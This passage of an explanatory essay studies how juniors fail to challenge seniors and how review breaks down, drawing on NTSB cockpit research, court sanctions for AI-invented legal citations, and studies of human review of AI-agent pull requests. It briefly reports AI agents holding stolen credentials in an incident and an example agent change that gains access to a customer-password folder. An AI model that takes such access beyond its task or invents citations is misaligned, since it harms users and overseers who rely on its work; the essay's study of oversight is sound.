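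The last step depended on evidence that two companies held separately. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, which at first showed no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

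The companies had been in contact for three days, but they made the connection only when they compared specific credentials and server names. Analysts who hand over a case could make such comparisons possible by listing the accounts, servers and addresses involved, even when they think the activity is harmless. A colleague who later sees one of these can then find the earlier case, even without suspecting that there was one.

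## Junior members who disagree with a senior

Sometimes a fact doesn't affect a decision because the person who knows it is junior to the person deciding. Airline crews are useful for studying this because their ranks are clear and a recorder preserves what the pilots said before an accident. The captain outranks the first officer, but the two usually take turns flying. Whoever isn't flying has to monitor the other pilot and challenge any mistakes.

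### What the accident counts show

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, looked for failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The review covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the NTSB had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. The crews made 302 errors, of which 70 were failures of this kind. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of them let through an error that the NTSB considered a cause of the accident.

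The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half the time. Circumstances may explain part of the difference, because captains often take the controls in bad weather and usually steer on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have mattered. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains flew half of such flights, the probability of 13 or more would be about 0.4 per cent.

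First officers may be slower to challenge captains than captains are to correct first officers. Flying also takes attention that a captain needs for making decisions. In a NASA simulator, captains who were flying took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine than captains who weren't. This could produce the same imbalance even if first officers spoke up freely. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the figure alone.

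The 31 accidents are also weak evidence of how often first officers speak up, because the study included no safe flights for comparison. Suppose captains make 1,000 dangerous errors and first officers challenge 950 of them in time. Any accidents will come from the other 50, so investigators will find a failure to challenge in every accident, just as they would if first officers had caught only 5 per cent of the errors.

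The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, but for only 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as skipping a checklist. In 20 of those 28 cases, the captain had failed to do something, such as abandon an unstable approach. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, explains that such failures are hard to challenge because there is no distinct moment at which the captain makes the mistake, so a first officer may keep waiting in the hope that the captain is about to act. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a statement that a switch is off is hard to dispute. A junior engineer may likewise find it easier to report a failed test than to say that a senior should have investigated further.

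The pilots were on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB had this information. The NTSB estimated that this was true of only about 3 to 10 per cent of flights at four airlines. A first officer who has just met the captain can't know how the captain will take a challenge. However, the NTSB lacked this information for more than half of the accidents it studied, so the true difference could be smaller.

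### Where a warning gets lost

A junior's warning works only if the junior notices the problem, trusts the observation enough to raise it, and states it clearly, and the senior then acts on it. The NTSB usually couldn't tell whether a first officer had missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet. According to its letter, a mistake in perception or reasoning rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage.

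Suppose a junior has noticed a problem. For the warning to work, the junior must trust what they saw and express it well, and the senior must accept it. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the warning works 51 per cent of the time. Teaching juniors to express themselves perfectly would raise this only to 64 per cent, because the other two steps could still fail.

Doubt can delay a junior member's warning until it is too late to help. In one of the 37 accidents, the captain hadn't worked out how long the remaining fuel would last. The first officer was concerned about this but didn't say so in time.

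Other people speak up but only hint at what they mean. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes an Avianca flight that ran out of fuel near New York in 1990. The crew told air traffic controllers only indirectly how urgent their situation was, and accepted instructions that delayed their landing. They could have received immediate help by declaring an emergency. The review links their behaviour, including how the junior crew members treated the captain, to respect for hierarchy in Colombian society. However, a single accident is weak evidence for a claim about a whole country.

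Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how rank affects the way pilots word corrections. They asked 157 American pilots to read eight descriptions of incidents in which a colleague was making a mistake, and to write down exactly what they would say. Captains had to correct a first officer, and first officers a captain, in the same incidents. In one incident, the colleague was flying towards a storm that appeared on the radar 25 miles ahead. The table gives examples of the six kinds of request.

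| Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands, and first officers mostly hinted. Both became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests, and statements of crew obligation rose from 4 to 16 per cent of first officers' requests, but hints were still the most common kind of request from first officers. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that first officers asked for permission 57 per cent of the time when they proposed to do something themselves, while captains announced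 what they were going to do 91 per cent of the time.

Women showed the same difference between ranks as men. The difference also appeared among 376 pilots from three European countries, but it was smaller than among the Americans. Fischer and Orasanu had expected the opposite, because American crews had seemed less hierarchical in earlier surveys of attitudes. People's stated attitudes to hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to how they address a superior.

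The researchers also asked 63 pilots how effective each kind of request would be. Both ranks rated statements of crew obligation above commands, even when the risk was high. Giving a reason made a request more effective without making it seem less direct. In the running example, a junior engineer who writes "this permission looks broad" is hinting. It would be better to state the problem and what to do about it without accusing anybody, as in "I think we need to find out what's in this folder before we merge, because the report never reads from it."

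Captains also gave first officers' hints fairly good ratings, but this doesn't show that hints are safe. The captains read each hint next to a description of the problem, whereas a busy captain who hasn't noticed the storm may not understand the hint. The researchers had also defined an effective request partly as one that maintained good relations within the crew.

The writing task probably also made speaking up look easier than it is. Pilots knew from the task what they needed to achieve, such as keeping the aircraft out of the storm, so they had no reason to doubt that there was a problem. They had time to choose their words, and no captain was sitting next to them.

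### Training crews to speak up

Airlines responded to accidents like these with crew resource management (CRM), which trains pilots to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the training developed. Early courses borrowed much of their material from business schools and tried to change pilots' attitudes. Pilots didn't particularly like the courses, and the lessons were hard to apply on the flight deck. Airlines later identified specific behaviours that crews could practise in simulators.

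In the cockpit procedure "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot says what he or she is about to do, a colleague checks that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. This gives a first officer a chance to object. It helps less when the captain's mistake is failing to act, because the captain then has nothing to announce. Airlines partly solve this by setting fixed points in a landing, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the speed and rate of descent must be within limits. The first officer can then point to a broken limit without arguing about the captain's judgement.

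CRM training also covers what to do when a captain ignores a warning. Under the "two-communication rule", a pilot who has spoken up twice without getting a proper response takes command. But Flight Safety Foundation (1988) explains that airline managers often soften the rule to require only that the pilot be "prepared" to take command. The pilot may then ask more questions instead, or appear to take control without doing so. The rule is easiest to apply when the captain says nothing. If the captain gives a confident but wrong answer, the pilot has to decide whether it counts as a proper response.

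The evidence for CRM is strongest for its effect on attitudes and weakest for its effect on accidents. Pilots express more support for its principles after a course, but in government research cited by the NTSB, attitudes tended to return to their earlier level without regular further training. Better attitudes also don't guarantee better behaviour. In Fischer and Orasanu's research, pilots who rated requests preferred appeals to the whole crew, but those who wrote their own mostly worded them according to rank.

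The National Research Council concluded from earlier studies that crew resource management (CRM) training changes how crews work, but that some programmes have much more effect than others. In the more effective ones, managers supported the training, instructors learned how to assess teamwork, and crews practised in simulators without risking their licences.

The NTSB noticed that in a simulator, the pilot who is flying may do everything right, leaving the other pilot with nothing to challenge. It suggested having the flying pilot make a mistake on purpose. Software teams could similarly have senior engineers occasionally approve a change with a planted fault, in a copy of the code that nobody will use. Juniors would practise contradicting a senior when little is at stake, and the team would learn how often they do it.

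Showing that CRM prevents accidents is much harder. The National Research Council says CRM increases the margin of safety, but relies on earlier publications for this claim. The NTSB recommended making CRM training compulsory but couldn't test its effect in the 37 accidents because more than 90 per cent of its records on that training were identical, leaving almost nothing to compare. Deaths per million passengers on US airlines fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but this was before CRM became compulsory, and other changes could also have made flying safer.

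GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that pilots had failed to apply CRM principles correctly in about 15 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Because this figure covers only accidents, it can't show how many CRM prevented, just as the NTSB's count can't show how often first officers speak up. CRM didn't eliminate the problem. Flight Safety Foundation reported on a 2009 crash, when CRM training was already compulsory, in which the first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach despite trouble with the flaps. The NTSB responded by asking for exercises that teach first officers to be assertive and captains to support assertive first officers.

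### Language models that help a junior disagree

A language model could make disagreement easier by producing its own arguments against the seniors' view, or by passing on a junior's objection anonymously. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the first idea with 48 Korean participants in 12 groups of four. They randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and one to be a "junior". They promised seniors 20,000 won and juniors 15,000. The junior would get another 5,000 if the seniors thought he or she had contributed enough. Everyone received 20,000 in the end.

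The groups had 20 minutes in a text chat to choose an employee to promote, and another 20 to choose a contractor. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a stable option and juniors an ambitious one, so that they would disagree. In one of the two discussions, a language model posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the process in that discussion, rating it 4.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.92 in the other. Their psychological safety, roughly how safe they felt to disagree, was also higher, at 4.08 compared with 3.67, but this difference wasn't significant.

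*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added the second idea and reported on 96 people in 24 groups, with the same roles and tasks. Every group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In the discussion with AI, half the groups had an AI that argued against the majority. In the other half, the AI also accepted private messages from the junior, reworded them and posted them as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature.

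Juniors' psychological safety averaged 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI only argued the other side, and 3.17 when it also passed on their views. The seniors' scores hardly changed.

The first two averages are misleading because the 2026 paper almost certainly includes the 12 groups from 2025. Its results for juniors whose AI only argued match the 2025 results to two decimal places. If these are the same juniors, they averaged 3.67 without AI, so the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83 for all 24 to average 4.25. Psychological safety therefore rose by about 0.4 points when the AI only argued, and fell by about 1.7 when it passed on the junior's views. Because of the overlap, the 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm the 2025 results for the arguing AI.

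Having the AI pass on the junior's views seems to have backfired because seniors didn't take the AI seriously. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an argument the AI had come up with, but when the argument was their own, they had to watch it fail and couldn't defend it without revealing who had written it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on, and some disliked how it had reworded their views. They rated their influence on the process at 2.42 out of 7.

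The seniors reacted like the participants in the Stockholm consensus meetings, who called back few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Having an AI raise an objection in place of a junior engineer may protect the engineer but make the objection easier to dismiss. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring groups to respond to the AI's counterarguments before they decide. In code review, the AI could ask why a change needs a new permission, and the software could block the merge until somebody answers.

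These experiments can't show whether AI leads to better decisions, because neither task had a correct answer. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, but seniors had three of the four votes, so this could reflect their majority as much as their rank. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they did so in anonymous chats with people who had no lasting power over them.

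### When deferring makes sense

Seniors are often right, and challenging them constantly takes time. Shively and colleagues note that even CRM, which encourages everyone to speak up, keeps one person in charge. Deference is efficient when the senior has seen the relevant evidence and is more accurate than the junior on the kind of case under review.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are unsafe. A junior engineer objects to 70 of the unsafe changes and, wrongly, to 270 of the safe ones. One senior reads every change and correctly judges 90 per cent of both the unsafe and the safe ones. Another senior approves every change without reading it. Each senior correctly judges 900 of the 1,000 changes, so their records look equally good.

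If the two engineers' mistakes are independent, the careful senior will approve 250 of the changes the junior objected to, and only 7 of these will be unsafe. The junior is right in about 3 per cent of these disagreements, so deferring is usually sensible. The senior who doesn't read the changes will approve all 340 that the junior objected to, of which 70 are unsafe. The junior is then right about 21 per cent of the time, roughly seven times as often, although the junior's skill and the senior's record are the same in both cases.

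Speaking up can still be worthwhile when the junior is probably wrong. If settling a disagreement takes ten minutes, it is worth doing with the careful senior whenever an unsafe change would cause more than about six hours of work. With the senior who doesn't read, the threshold is about 50 minutes. A leaked password could easily cause more work than either, while a badly named variable probably wouldn't. Checking all 250 disagreements with the careful senior would take about 42 hours, so a team that argued about every small objection would waste a lot of time.

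Rank is weak evidence that a senior has looked at the right thing. A first checker's good reputation doesn't show what they checked this time, and an experienced law partner who inserts an AI's citation without looking it up has no evidence that it is correct. General skill also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular kind of case. A senior engineer who is excellent at speeding up reports may know less about storage permissions than a junior who set them up last month.

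A junior can often find out whether deferring makes sense by asking what the senior checked. "Did you look at what's in the folder?" is easier to say to a superior than "I think you're wrong", and it is more specific than a hint. If the senior looked and found only test data, the question has taken one short message. If the senior didn't look, one of them can do so before the merge.

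## AI-invented citations that passed between lawyers

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent these decisions. A lawyer can look up a decision in a legal database within minutes, so an invented citation is much easier to catch than a faint tumour or a well-hidden attack. When several lawyers miss one, probably none of them looked it up. Courts often demand sworn explanations afterwards, which show what each lawyer assumed about the others. The lawyers in these cases used chatbots and AI research tools, not agents, but they passed drafts to one another much as engineers do with pull requests.

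### A supervisor's additions

In 2025 Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing the state's former prisons commissioner. The commissioner's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, filed two motions that contained five false citations in total. In her *Sanctions Order* (2025) for the case, Johnson v. Dunn, Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama explained how this happened.

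William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported two of the arguments and added the results to the drafts without looking them up. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He didn't know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and he told the court that he didn't typically check citations his supervisors added.

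Lunsford, who led the practice group, didn't read the first motion. He scanned the second, mainly for its facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He said that Reeves had already reviewed it, and that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer. Students in the Berlin experiments also checked less when they believed they had a partner. But Reeves had written this part of the motion, so his review couldn't count as a second look.

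Younger lawyers in the group normally wrote the drafts, and supervisors read them afterwards. Lunsford said that Reeves rarely added citations, that whoever added one was expected to make sure it was accurate, and that he wouldn't have expected Cranford to check a supervisor's citations. So a supervisor's additions didn't get a second reader. Cranford never found a mistake to object to, unlike a first officer who notices one and keeps quiet.

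His habit had probably seemed harmless. After the hearing, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the same lawyers. Morgan Lewis's 28 reviewers found no other invented citation. If Cranford had looked up every citation his supervisors added over the previous two years, he would probably have found no invented ones until these two motions.

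### Who answers for a shared filing

Reeves wanted to take the blame alone, but Manasco gave all three lawyers the same sanction. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She thought a fine would be too weak because fines in earlier cases hadn't stopped other lawyers from doing the same thing.

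The usual rule against unsupported filings didn't cover this type of motion, so Manasco had to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. She found it in Reeves's disregard of repeated warnings and in the other two lawyers' complete failure to check. Cranford had signed, and even a spot check would have exposed the problem because the first motion had four false citations in a row. Lunsford had let the team use his name and had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to.

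However, Manasco didn't sanction lawyers just because their names were on a motion. She released an associate who was named on the first motion but hadn't worked on it. She also released Lynette Potter, who had written about the dangers of misusing AI in legal work, because Cranford had put her name on the second motion by mistake.

Manasco released the firm too, because it had warned its lawyers about invented material since 2023 and required written permission and full checks for research with AI tools. This seems a little generous. The firm's AI policy was sensible, but its review policy had a gap. At the hearing, its general counsel accepted that the firm needed to make clear that juniors must verify what they sign, even if a senior sent it to them.

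Courts differ on how much a co-signer must do. Manasco cited a Wyoming case in which the judge sanctioned lawyers who had never received the motions but had let a colleague sign for them. She also cited a Florida case in which the judge sanctioned a local lawyer who filed a document that colleagues from elsewhere had prepared with AI. But a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules and sanctioned only two (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. That may be a fair reason for leniency, but accepting responsibility afterwards doesn't get the citations checked before filing, and a lawyer who receives a brief at the last minute may have no time to check them.

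### An outline of unknown origin

Lacey v. State Farm involved two law firms. Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, which had withheld documents it considered legally privileged. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle the dispute, and he asked both sides for a short brief. His order and the lawyers' sworn statements, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how her lawyers prepared Lacey's brief.

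Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for another trial. He made an outline with the help of CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini, and on 9 April he emailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and neither of them asked whether he had.

The associate who wrote the brief looked up the cases he had found himself, but assumed that somebody had already checked the ones in Copeland's outline. The K&L Gates partner trusted Copeland after years of working with him, and gave only high-level comments. On 13 April Copeland's firm took over the final preparation and filing. The K&L Gates partner expected this to include a citation check, while Copeland assumed that the lawyers drafting the brief had done one.

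About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had been trained, and neither of its two lawyers on the brief had access. The block didn't protect the firm, because the AI's text arrived in an email from a trusted colleague.

### The correction that missed most of the errors

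Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he tried to read the decisions it cited. He couldn't find one of them, and another didn't contain the words the lawyers had quoted from it. On the afternoon of 14 April he emailed the lawyers about these two. About two hours later they filed a version that fixed both but left around half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email described the two references as "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI.

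Wilner's order attributes this second filing to K&L Gates, but according to the sworn statements, Copeland filed it and the K&L Gates associate wrote the email. The statements are probably right, since the brief carries Copeland's signature.

The K&L Gates partner said he had thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations Wilner had raised, and perhaps caused by trouble uploading the document. But Wilner had looked up only several of the cases, so his two examples were only a sample of the errors. If seven of the other 25 citations were faulty, checking five of them at random would have had about an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one more.

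A firm of about 440 lawyers made a similar mistake in Illinois. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes how the firm's lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cases in a brief was false. Opponents then found fourteen places where the cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The drafter, a partner who had used ChatGPT, knew that other partners would review her work, while the lead lawyer didn't think his final review included checking cases. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

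Wilner next required a sworn review of every citation in Lacey's brief. Copeland and the two K&L Gates lawyers each stated that they had personally checked them all, and Copeland added that he had compared findings with his colleagues. Their lists of errors are nearly identical. All three place one passage on page 477 of a decision, although Wilner had already told them he found it on page 483. Comparing notes may have helped them find more errors, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate checks would have been.

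Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was equivalent to bad faith. He criticised the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check, and "perhaps most egregiously" the second filing, which still didn't disclose the source of the research. He threw out the brief, refused Lacey's requests about the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, calling the episode "a collective debacle" and accepting the lawyers' apologies.

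Manasco, by contrast, had sanctioned individual lawyers and released their firm. Holding the firms responsible makes sense in Lacey because neither firm checked the citations that passed between them. But it also harmed Lacey herself, who lost her request although Wilner considered her blameless.

### Disclosure, a named checker and a blind check

In Johnson, Cranford deferred to a supervisor instead of checking the citations. In Lacey, the lawyers who received the outline didn't know it contained AI-generated text. The problems overlap, since Cranford also didn't know ChatGPT had been used and the K&L Gates lawyers also trusted a senior colleague, but the same remedy wouldn't have worked equally well in both cases.

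Disclosure would probably have been enough in Lacey. The associate was already looking up the cases he had found himself, so he would presumably have looked up Copeland's if he had known they came from AI tools. Disclosure is a less promising remedy in Johnson, because Reeves was breaking his firm's rules by using ChatGPT without permission, and labeling the citations would have meant admitting it. A strict ban can therefore discourage the disclosure that reviewers need.

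People who know that AI wrote something may also fail to check it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana who wrote a brief with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. A label such as "nobody has looked these up yet" might be more useful than "made with AI", because the recipient would know what remains to be done. It would also cover citations copied from old briefs, which Lunsford described as his group's usual source.

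A named checker would very likely have prevented the failure in Lacey, where each firm thought the other had checked the citations. When Copeland's firm took over, either firm only had to ask who was checking them. But naming a checker may not be enough. In Johnson, Cranford was already responsible for what he signed, but in practice he did not check his supervisors' additions. Butler Snow would have had to tell him explicitly to check those too, or give the job to someone outside the group.

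A blind citation check looks like the best remedy for Johnson. The checker would get a list of every citation and the claim it supports, without learning who added or approved each one. In the first motion, tracked changes showed Cranford which text came from Reeves. A checker without that information would have had no reason to skip Reeves's citations. In Lacey, having any check matters more than blinding it, although blinding could have helped with the correction. Someone who hears that two citations are wrong will probably look at only those two. Working from a plain list of all 27 would mean checking every one, which would take a little over two hours at five minutes each.

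Software can confirm that a case exists, but that check would miss many of the errors. One false citation in Johnson was to a real case about criminal sentencing, which the motion cited on the right to gather evidence. Several false citations in Lacey attributed invented quotations to real decisions. To catch errors like these, somebody has to read the cited passage and compare it with the claim.

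Code review rarely has such clear answers, but some parts of it do. A team could list every new permission in a pull request, without the author's name or any earlier approvals, and have someone check whether the code uses each one. In the example of the junior engineer, this would have shown that the report never reads from the folder.

### What large firms changed

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's most profitable law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented citations in an emergency motion. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told the judge that its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI, where they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers hadn't followed this policy for the motion. The firm's general review of citations also missed the errors, some of which seemed to be human mistakes. The firm listed corrections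 to 21 paragraphs of the motion.

The Sullivan & Cromwell case is a warning against relying on a citation check just because a firm has one. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problems in the court document, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell hasn't disclosed which lawyers were responsible, and a spokesperson declined to comment for Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The reviewers may have hurried, deferred to a colleague or seen only an earlier draft.

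Sullivan & Cromwell re-examined its other filings in the case and is considering changes to its training and review. Another firm, Buchalter, avoided formal sanctions in Oregon in November 2025 after one of its lawyers took responsibility and the firm promised more education about AI, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. Education alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell had both already warned their lawyers, and the drafter in Illinois had published on the dangers of using AI without verification.

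Butler Snow went further and promised a new procedure before every filing, in which someone must confirm that each legal citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. This addresses the failure in Johnson better than another warning about AI would, because it applies wherever a citation came from. The description in Manasco's order doesn't specify who does the review, and the procedure will help little if juniors still don't check citations that a supervisor has added.

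### How often review fails

All these cases came to light because an opponent or a judge noticed something. When a colleague catches an invented citation before filing, the court usually has no record of it. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 court documents with AI-invented or otherwise faulty material from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times. But the collection relies on contributions from the public and includes people who represented themselves. Like the NTSB's accident counts, it can't show how often review fails.

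The audit of Butler Snow's filings comes closer, because it counted the sound citations too. It found no further invented citations among 2,400, which would normally suggest a rate below about 1 in 800. But the filings all involved one small group of lawyers, and some dated from 2023, before Reeves began using AI. Colleagues may have caught the invented citations, or there may have been hardly any to catch. A firm would have to examine the early drafts as well as the final filings to tell which.

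## Code review after AI agents began writing most of the code

Courts see only the invented citations that lawyers fail to catch. Software companies have a fuller record because their review tools log who approved each pull request and what they wrote about it, whether or not anything went wrong. Researchers have used these logs to study what happens to human review when AI agents write much of the code. But the logs don't record who read the code, and studies of similar data have reached opposite conclusions.

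### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, when about 90 per cent of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

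The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review, in which an AI system reads the change and posts comments, rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Silent approvals, those without any written comment, stayed at around half of all pull requests.

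The volume of pull requests had tripled, so these percentages don't mean that people stopped writing comments. The table applies the percentages to 100 pull requests before the increase and to the 310 the company would have handled afterwards.

| What humans did | Before (100 pull requests) | After (310 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
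| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and each commented on about as many pull requests as before but silently approved almost twice as many. A direct count by He and colleagues showed the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review, so most of the extra pull requests were silently approved or got no human review. The number with no human review rose about ninefold.

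Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-authored changes than towards others. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But a comparison within the same month can't detect a loss of care that affected all changes equally, as one would expect if reviewers had too much to do.

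Part of the drop in human review was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If a company decides that nobody needs to read a change, reviewers aren't at fault for not reading it, though the decision may still be a bad one.

### What the revert rate can and can't show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if thinner review had let through many more obvious faults. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week of an AI-authored change than within a week of their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new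 feature, so they were probably just busier.

This is good evidence against a collapse in quality. However, people revert a change only if they notice the fault fairly soon. In the running example, the report runs faster and the tests pass, so nobody sees a reason to undo the agent's change, even though the agent can now read a folder of customer passwords.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 changes a company makes, 20 visibly break something and get reverted, and one opens a security hole that stays hidden for a year. If the number of changes triples and weaker review doubles the rate of hidden holes, the company will still revert 2 per cent of its changes (60 out of 3,000), but it will have six hidden holes instead of one.

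The test of follow-up fixes has similar gaps. It counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it misses a fault that a colleague repairs. It also compares AI-authored changes with other changes from the same month, so it would show no difference if overloaded reviewers were missing more faults in both. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Security incidents and careful audits of old code would be better evidence of hidden faults, but the company's pull request data contains neither.

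AI reviewers may have caught some of what people no longer looked for. The largest study of their effect on review, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 public projects. In some projects, reviews started by an AI agent or involving several agents led to faster decisions than human-only reviews. But most combinations of human and AI reviewers were associated with more warning signs of poor review, such as very large changes or reliance on the same reviewer for most of an author's work. These signs describe the review process and don't measure how many faults were missed. Projects also tended to use agents to review larger changes, so the agents may not have caused the additional warning signs.

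### Whether reviewers get used to agents

Reviewers might also become more lenient with practice, whatever their workload. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public repositories. They put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths.

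People approved the change in 27.9 per cent of the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent of the last tenth. Explicit requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent of reviews, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approval is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, because the halves average out the extremes. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

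Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people check less after repeatedly finding nothing wrong. This would be the same kind of complacency that the laboratory crews showed with automated aids. But approvals could also have risen because agents improved during 2025, the changes became easier to review, or reviewers became more lenient towards everyone.

To separate experience from the passage of time, the researchers fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent-written changes the person had already reviewed. Both numbers only go up, so the method depends on people working at an uneven pace. Someone who does ten reviews in a week and then none for a month gains a lot of experience while the date hardly moves, then gains none while the date advances. More experience went with more approval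 for 65 per cent of reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46 per cent, about what would be expected by chance. This favours experience as the explanation, but the median reviewer in the study had just 17 reviews, which is very little data for telling two such similar trends apart.

The changes didn't get shorter over the period, so reviewers weren't simply approving smaller ones. But length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and an agent's code may get better without getting shorter.

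The researchers also collected reviews of human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, the approval rate was 7 percentage points lower for agents' changes than for people's. By June it was 10 points higher, partly because approval of people's changes had fallen. A general rise in leniency can't explain this shift, but better agents could, since they would raise approval only for agents' changes. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so an improvement in one product can't explain the trend. But all three received updates that year, so they may all have improved. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and accept that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved.

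The approval rate also depends on how many times reviewers comment before approving, because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. A reviewer who comments on a change twice and then approves it has approved in one review out of three, whereas commenting only once first would make it one out of two. Part of the rise could therefore reflect fewer rounds of discussion before approvals that would have come anyway.

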